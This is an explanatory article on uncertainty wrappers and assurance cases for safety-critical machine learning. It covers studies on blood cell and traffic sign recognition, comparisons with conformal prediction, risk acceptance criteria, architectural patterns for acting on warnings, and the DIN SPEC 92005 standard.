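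The study tested only part of the wrapper, leaving out the scope model on the grounds that all samples came from the intended scope. All the donors were healthy, so the results don't show how reliable the estimates would be for blood from patients with an immune disorder, where a scope check would matter most.

### Traffic signs in sequence

A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, and combining them should give a better answer than any single one. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues took a majority vote over up to ten successive pictures. This cut the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%, and the error rate at the tenth picture was 3.69%.

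Estimating the uncertainty of the vote is harder. Errors in successive pictures are not independent, since fog that hides a sign in one picture usually hides it in the next, so multiplying the error probabilities of the individual pictures would be wrong. The extended wrapper instead gives its decision tree facts about the series, such as the share of pictures that agree with the vote and how certain their estimates were. Using only these two factors gave the best result.

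The researchers used 1,307 series of real pictures of German signs and added artificial rain, dirt, blur and other defects in realistic combinations. The Brier score fell from 0.0661 for the ordinary wrapper on single pictures to 0.0356 for the extended wrapper with voting. Voting without the new factors reached 0.0498, so both the voting and the new factors contributed. Multiplying the probabilities gave a score of 0.0490, but the resulting estimates were badly overconfident.

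The extended wrapper gave its lowest bound, an error probability of at most 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, for 65.9% of the cases. Under the exact formula, a bound this low requires at least 956 independent calibration cases without an error. The researchers had far more pictures, but they made 28 altered versions of each series and used ten pictures from each version. The number of independent cases is therefore much smaller than the number of pictures, and the stated confidence is probably too high. As in the blood cell study, the wrapper had no scope model.

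### Abrupt jumps

A decision tree has sharp boundaries. If it splits at a distance of 15 metres, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres can get very different estimates, although the pictures are almost the same. The bounds remain statistically valid, but the jump is hard to explain to a user, and a small measurement error can cause it.

Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives to the single tree on simulated street scenes, using about 400,000 cases for evaluation. Some average many trees, and others let a case belong partly to several branches. All five softened the jumps, but only the random forest, an average of ordinary trees, improved the Brier score, from 0.1218 to 0.1191. Its overconfidence was 0.059, while the single tree had almost none. The smoother methods were also harder to interpret and took more computing time, so the researchers did not recommend any one method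 for general use.

The measurement may exaggerate the difference in overconfidence. The usual calculation groups cases with identical estimates and compares each group's estimate with its observed error rate. A tree produces a limited number of distinct values, each shared by many cases. A smooth method can give nearly every case its own value, and a group of one has an observed error rate of either 0 or 1, which differs from any estimate between them. The figures for the "soft" decision tree fit this explanation, since poor calibration accounts for 0.16238 of its total score of 0.16239. If the researchers grouped the cases this way, the random forest may be a better alternative than it appears.

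### Comparison with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another method that works with any model and provides a statistical guarantee. It usually outputs a set of answers instead of one answer with an error probability. For a blurred sign, the set might contain the speed limits 50, 60 and 80, and for a clear sign, only 50. Developers use calibration data to set the threshold for including an answer, so that the sets contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases.

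The standard guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets could contain the right answer 99% of the time in sunshine and only 80% in fog and still meet the 95% target. The wrapper's guarantee applies to each leaf, so fog can have its own bound if a quality factor measures it and there are enough foggy calibration cases. Both methods depend on calibration data that resemble the cases in use.

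Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. A combination of the two was best at adjusting the size of a set of answers to the difficulty of the case and at keeping the guarantee for different kinds of cases. The wrapper therefore suits a system that must act on one answer and needs an estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong, while conformal prediction suits a user who can work with a shortlist, such as a doctor deciding which conditions to test for next.

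The wrapper's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the blood cell, time-series and pedestrian studies also have authors from Fraunhofer IESE. An outside team might choose different quality factors, or data that suit the method less well.

### Use in practice

Popp, Jöckel and colleagues (2025) continued the work on blood cells in *A User‐Centric Approach to Reliable Automated Flow Cytometry Data Analysis*, which combines a model for sorting cells with prototype software that laboratory staff can use themselves. Kläs is a co-author, and the team includes cell therapy researchers from another Fraunhofer institute. They propose uncertainty estimates to guide users while the model is in operation, along with analyses of the model's overall quality. They leave clinical use and pharmaceutical research, where regulation is strict, to future studies.

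The automotive engineering company IAV worked with Fraunhofer IESE to apply the wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components. The institute's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a series of workshops with practical training for IAV's staff. The hope is that a system with dependable estimates of its model's uncertainty can rely less on worst-case assumptions and keep its normal function running more often. The project description gives no error rates or other measurements, so it doesn't show how well the wrapper worked on IAV's component.

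## How can uncertainty estimates support a safety argument?

A bound on a model's error rate describes one component, while safety depends on the whole system and where people use it. A car whose sign recognition misses at most one stop sign in 500 may be safe if it also has a map of the junctions, but dangerous if its controller ignores warnings about doubtful images. Someone still has to decide whether one in 500 is good enough. Some errors also matter more than others, since missing a stop sign can cause a crash, while seeing one that isn't there usually causes an unnecessary stop.

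For conventional software, safety standards answer that last question mostly with tables. Engineers assign each function a Safety Integrity Level based on its risk, and the tables list suitable development measures for each level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this hardly works for learned models. The measures are meant for code that people write, and the standards don't specify how effective each measure has to be, so nobody can check whether a new one for machine learning is equally good. Numerical targets exist for whole safety functions, but at the highest level a function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand.

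One proposal is to use an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose a factory uses an infrared camera to detect workers near a robot. The claim is that the detection component reports every worker who enters the area. The evidence might be test recordings of people walking in at different times of day. The argument is that the recordings cover the conditions in this factory and that a worker always looks warmer than the background. This last point is an assumption that thick clothing could make false, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear there.

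Other assumptions concern components made by other companies. If the argument requires that the camera never sends a frozen picture, the camera's manufacturer can support that assumption with its own assurance case. The robot's manufacturer can then build the case for the whole system partly from its suppliers' cases.

### How safe is safe enough?

In 2021 Kläs, Adler, Jöckel, Groß and Jan Reich proposed judging a learned model by two risk acceptance criteria (rules for deciding what risk is tolerable). Each criterion has its own branch of the safety argument.

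Under the ALARP criterion ("as low as reasonably practicable"), developers reduce risk until further measures would cost too much for the safety they add. What counts as practicable changes as technology improves, which suits a young field. But the lowest practicable risk may still be too high. A state-of-the-art model might misread one stop sign in 200, and a car that relied on it would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way.

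The other criterion is therefore a fixed numerical target, and there are several ways to derive one. Minimum Endogenous Mortality requires that a product add very little to the risk of death people already face, so it allows only extremely low failure rates. GAMAB, a French abbreviation, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, but often no existing machine does the same job. A positive risk balance compares the machine with the people who do the job today, for example by expecting automated cars to crash less often than human drivers, and can give a less demanding target.

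Meeting a target isn't enough by itself either. If a device warns of a minor danger, its target might be so easy that its developers could meet it without making cheap improvements. The ALARP branch requires them to keep reducing the risk after they meet the target.

The example in the 2021 proposal is a mobile robot that carries material around a factory. Forklift drivers watch how people move, make eye contact and notice hand signals. A robot that does the same needs a model to recognise when a person is giving way. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave, so the target is to make this error in at most one of N cases.

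The two branches use evidence from different stages of the work. For ALARP, developers show that they specified the task carefully, kept improving the model while the improvements were worth the effort, and looked for its weaknesses. For the target, they need a final test on data not used to build the model. Both branches also need evidence from operation. With an uncertainty estimate, the robot can act more cautiously when poor light makes gestures hard to read, which reduces the risk. A scope check can detect conditions in which the test result no longer applies.

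Choosing N is one of the hardest decisions, but the five researchers leave it open in their example because it depends on the function and its surroundings. They also concede that critics could attack both branches, because little is known about which measures work best for learned models and there is little practical experience with the numerical targets. They propose collecting data during operation and improving the argument over time. They leave open whether a standard should require an assurance case, provide a generic one to fill in, or use one to develop a better checklist.

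### A stop sign in numbers

Kläs and colleagues worked out the target branch in 2022 with an invented example of a model that detects stop signs on German roads. The model is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, at a confidence level of 99.99%. To meet this limit, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test pictures, assuming the labels are perfect and nobody uses the model outside its scope.

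Dropping these ideal conditions and adding checks during operation gives a longer calculation:

p_unsafe ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out − d_miss) + p_out × (1 − d_out)

Here p_unsafe is the probability of a miss without a warning, and p_test is the upper bound on missed signs from the test. The example sets p_out, the probability of use outside the scope, at 0.05%. The term d_miss is the share of misses that a runtime check catches. The check caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but this supports a d_miss of only about 30% at 99.99% confidence. The term d_out is the share of out-of-scope use that the system detects. GPS detects 99% of driving abroad, which makes up half of that use, so d_out is 49.5%.

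Wrong labels make the target harder to meet. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a missed sign, so if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the permitted test result is 0.1 percentage points lower. The table shows the highest p_test that still meets the target as each part is added to the calculation.

| Included in the calculation | All labels correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
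|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Runtime check for misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The runtime check improves the result by 0.06 percentage points, less than the wrong labels worsen it. Under the exact formula for the wrapper's bounds, 200 misses in 100,000 pictures give a p_test of about 0.26%, so a model with that many misses would narrowly fail even with every check and perfect labels. The calculation also ignores false alarms. A check that raised a warning for every picture would catch every miss, but the car could never use the model.

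### Acting on a warning

A warning makes a car safer only if the car responds to it. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares possible responses, using the example of two trucks driving close together. The rear truck has to know how hard the front truck could brake, which depends on the grip of the front truck's tyres. Without an estimate, it must assume the best possible grip and keep a long distance. A learned model could estimate the grip, but if the estimate is too low, the rear truck drives too close.

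The researchers propose four patterns:

- An uncertainty supervisor receives one estimate with its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a fixed limit, it replaces the estimate with the worst-case value.
- A safety margin selector receives the uncertainty for every possible value and chooses one cautious enough to meet the limit.
- The adaptive versions of both change the limit with the situation, for instance by accepting more uncertainty when a human driver is supervising.

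In a simulation with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the worst-case assumption required an average distance of 14.7 metres. The supervisor reduced this to 12.6 metres and the margin selector to 10.6. The adaptive margin selector required 10.4 metres, so adapting the limit added little. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, which is closer to a human's, the best pattern also saved 4.3 metres, but the worst-case assumption required 33.4 metres, so the saving fell from 29% to 13%.

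The researchers assumed an error distribution for the grip estimates instead of using a real model. They set the acceptable uncertainty at one in 100,000 with a supervising driver and one in a million without. To justify a bound of one in a million at 99.99% confidence, an uncertainty wrapper would need about 9.2 million independent calibration cases without an error. The lowest bound in the later study of traffic sign series was 0.72%. The simulation is therefore better evidence for how the patterns compare than for how closely trucks could safely drive.

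Outside researchers have tried the patterns in aviation. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) treats two of them as variations of a single pattern, in which a safe value replaces a doubtful one. The paper also identifies additional requirements that were not obvious from the original proposal.

### Assurance cases for data scientists

Safety engineers have special software for assurance cases, but the data scientists who produce much of the evidence about a learned model seldom know it. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a framework for data scientists. It uses the programming language Python and Jupyter Notebook, a program for documents that combine text, working code and its results.

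A pyAC case has three kinds of building block. A claim states what should be true, a measure is a way to support it, and a blueprint gives step-by-step instructions and code for carrying out the measure. When data scientists apply a blueprint to their project, a notebook records the results, their conclusion, and which versions of the data and model they used. An auditor can read the notebook or repeat the analysis. The team can also transfer the evidence to a safety engineer's tool.

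The example concerns the quality of test data, which must meet the same conditions as the wrapper's calibration data, including correct labels. In the blueprint, confident learning is used to find labels on pictures of traffic signs that are probably wrong, and the data scientist checks and corrects them. This correction belongs to the ALARP branch, but it also helps with the target. In the stop-sign example with only a test result, a label error rate of 0.1% cuts the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64. Someone still has to estimate how many wrong labels remain after the correction.

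Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the framework but do not measure whether it saves time or leads to better arguments. Their team included people from the machine manufacturer TRUMPF and the University of York, whose researchers have developed their own guidance on assuring machine learning.

### Objections to assurance cases

People who must argue that their own product is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is (confirmation bias), and a neat diagram can make their argument look more convincing than it should. As one safeguard, an assurance case lists its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them one by one. Adler and Kläs also recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test a claim after the system goes into use. For example, if the argument assumes that cyclists rarely enter a work yard, the operator can count them. But these measurements correct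 the argument only after people have been exposed to the risk.

Trade secrets make outside review harder. A supplier can hide the internal details of its assurance case and share only the claims and assumptions. Adler and Kläs acknowledge that this has limits, because another company may know enough to find a counterargument the supplier missed.

Weak evidence is a more basic problem. Beining (2021), in *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, stresses that an assurance case needs strong evidence to be convincing and is neither a proof nor a checklist. An assurance case can't lower a model's error rate, but it can explain why using the model may still be sensible, especially as an extra protective function that addresses a risk people currently accept. For example, an imperfect camera that spots workers disabling a safety device may be better than no camera.

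Two auditors may reach different verdicts even when the evidence is good. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for relying on these methods when deciding whether to deploy critical systems. They suggest that the claims at the top of the two branches might serve as common criteria, though this was still under study in 2022. Guidance is still developing, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates.

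Assurance cases also take more work than checklists and require expertise in both safety and data science, a rare combination. They make most sense where no adequate checklist exists. *Safety in AI systems*, an article from Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN), describes them as suitable for technologies that people have too little experience using in safety-critical settings.

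### Recommendations to policymakers

Many of these objections came up in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. Adler and Klaes presented their proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, statutory accident insurers, and commissions for workplace safety and standardisation. Members of national, European and international working groups on AI safety also took part. The discussion centred on factory machinery and gave a first impression of whether the idea was practical, but nobody tested an assurance case on a real machine.

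The project made three recommendations. Governments should create and help pay for experimental spaces where companies can try out assurance cases, because the first companies to do so bear the costs of work that later benefits others. Governments should also speed up standardisation and give small companies and universities a reason to take part. Safety engineers should move from checklists to explicit arguments, while AI developers should adopt the rigour of safety engineering.

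European law has since moved closest to the first recommendation. The draft AI Act provided for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision, and the final act of June 2024 kept them. Adler and Klaes noted that the draft did not mention assurance cases, and the final act does not require them. The EU's new Machinery Regulation may require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning. On one reading, however, its definition leaves out models that stop learning after training, such as a fixed sign-recognition network.

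Standards are taking longer. A reference list from DIN includes the AI Act, a December 2025 draft of a European standard on record-keeping by AI systems, and DIN SPEC 92005, the document on uncertainty for which Kläs was deputy chair.

### DIN SPEC 92005

DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2024), gives developers a common vocabulary for uncertainty in machine learning, an overview of methods for estimating it, and requirements for using them. The requirements and recommendations fall under twelve headings, including statistical confidence, overconfidence, awareness of the current situation, and how well people can understand the results. An annex works through two examples, a landing drone and a traffic sign recogniser with an uncertainty wrapper.

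In a Fraunhofer IESE article, Kläs calls the document a major step towards managing uncertainty better. Several headings match the wrapper's design, including "separation of concerns" and "agnosticism", which means that a method works with any model. Since the wrapper's co-inventor helped to lead the work, the wrapper's inclusion in the annex is not an independent endorsement.

A DIN SPEC is easier to produce than a full standard. KAN (2024) explains that as few as three organisations can write one, and that they need not represent different interests. DIN does not require the group to reach a consensus, whereas the committees that write full standards aim for a position all their experts can share. A DIN SPEC can therefore appear within months, and it can later become the basis of a full standard.

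For workplace safety, KAN wants full standards wherever possible, because employers, workers and other affected groups should have a say. DIN SPEC 92005 fits that position because, according to DIN, it sets no uncertainty criteria for safety functions, such as detecting people in a dangerous area, or for assistance systems. A manufacturer can use it to choose and describe a method, but must justify the acceptable level of uncertainty elsewhere, for example in an assurance case. The first regular review is due in early 2027, three years after publication. The original group can then keep the document, revise it, withdraw it or propose turning it into a full standard.
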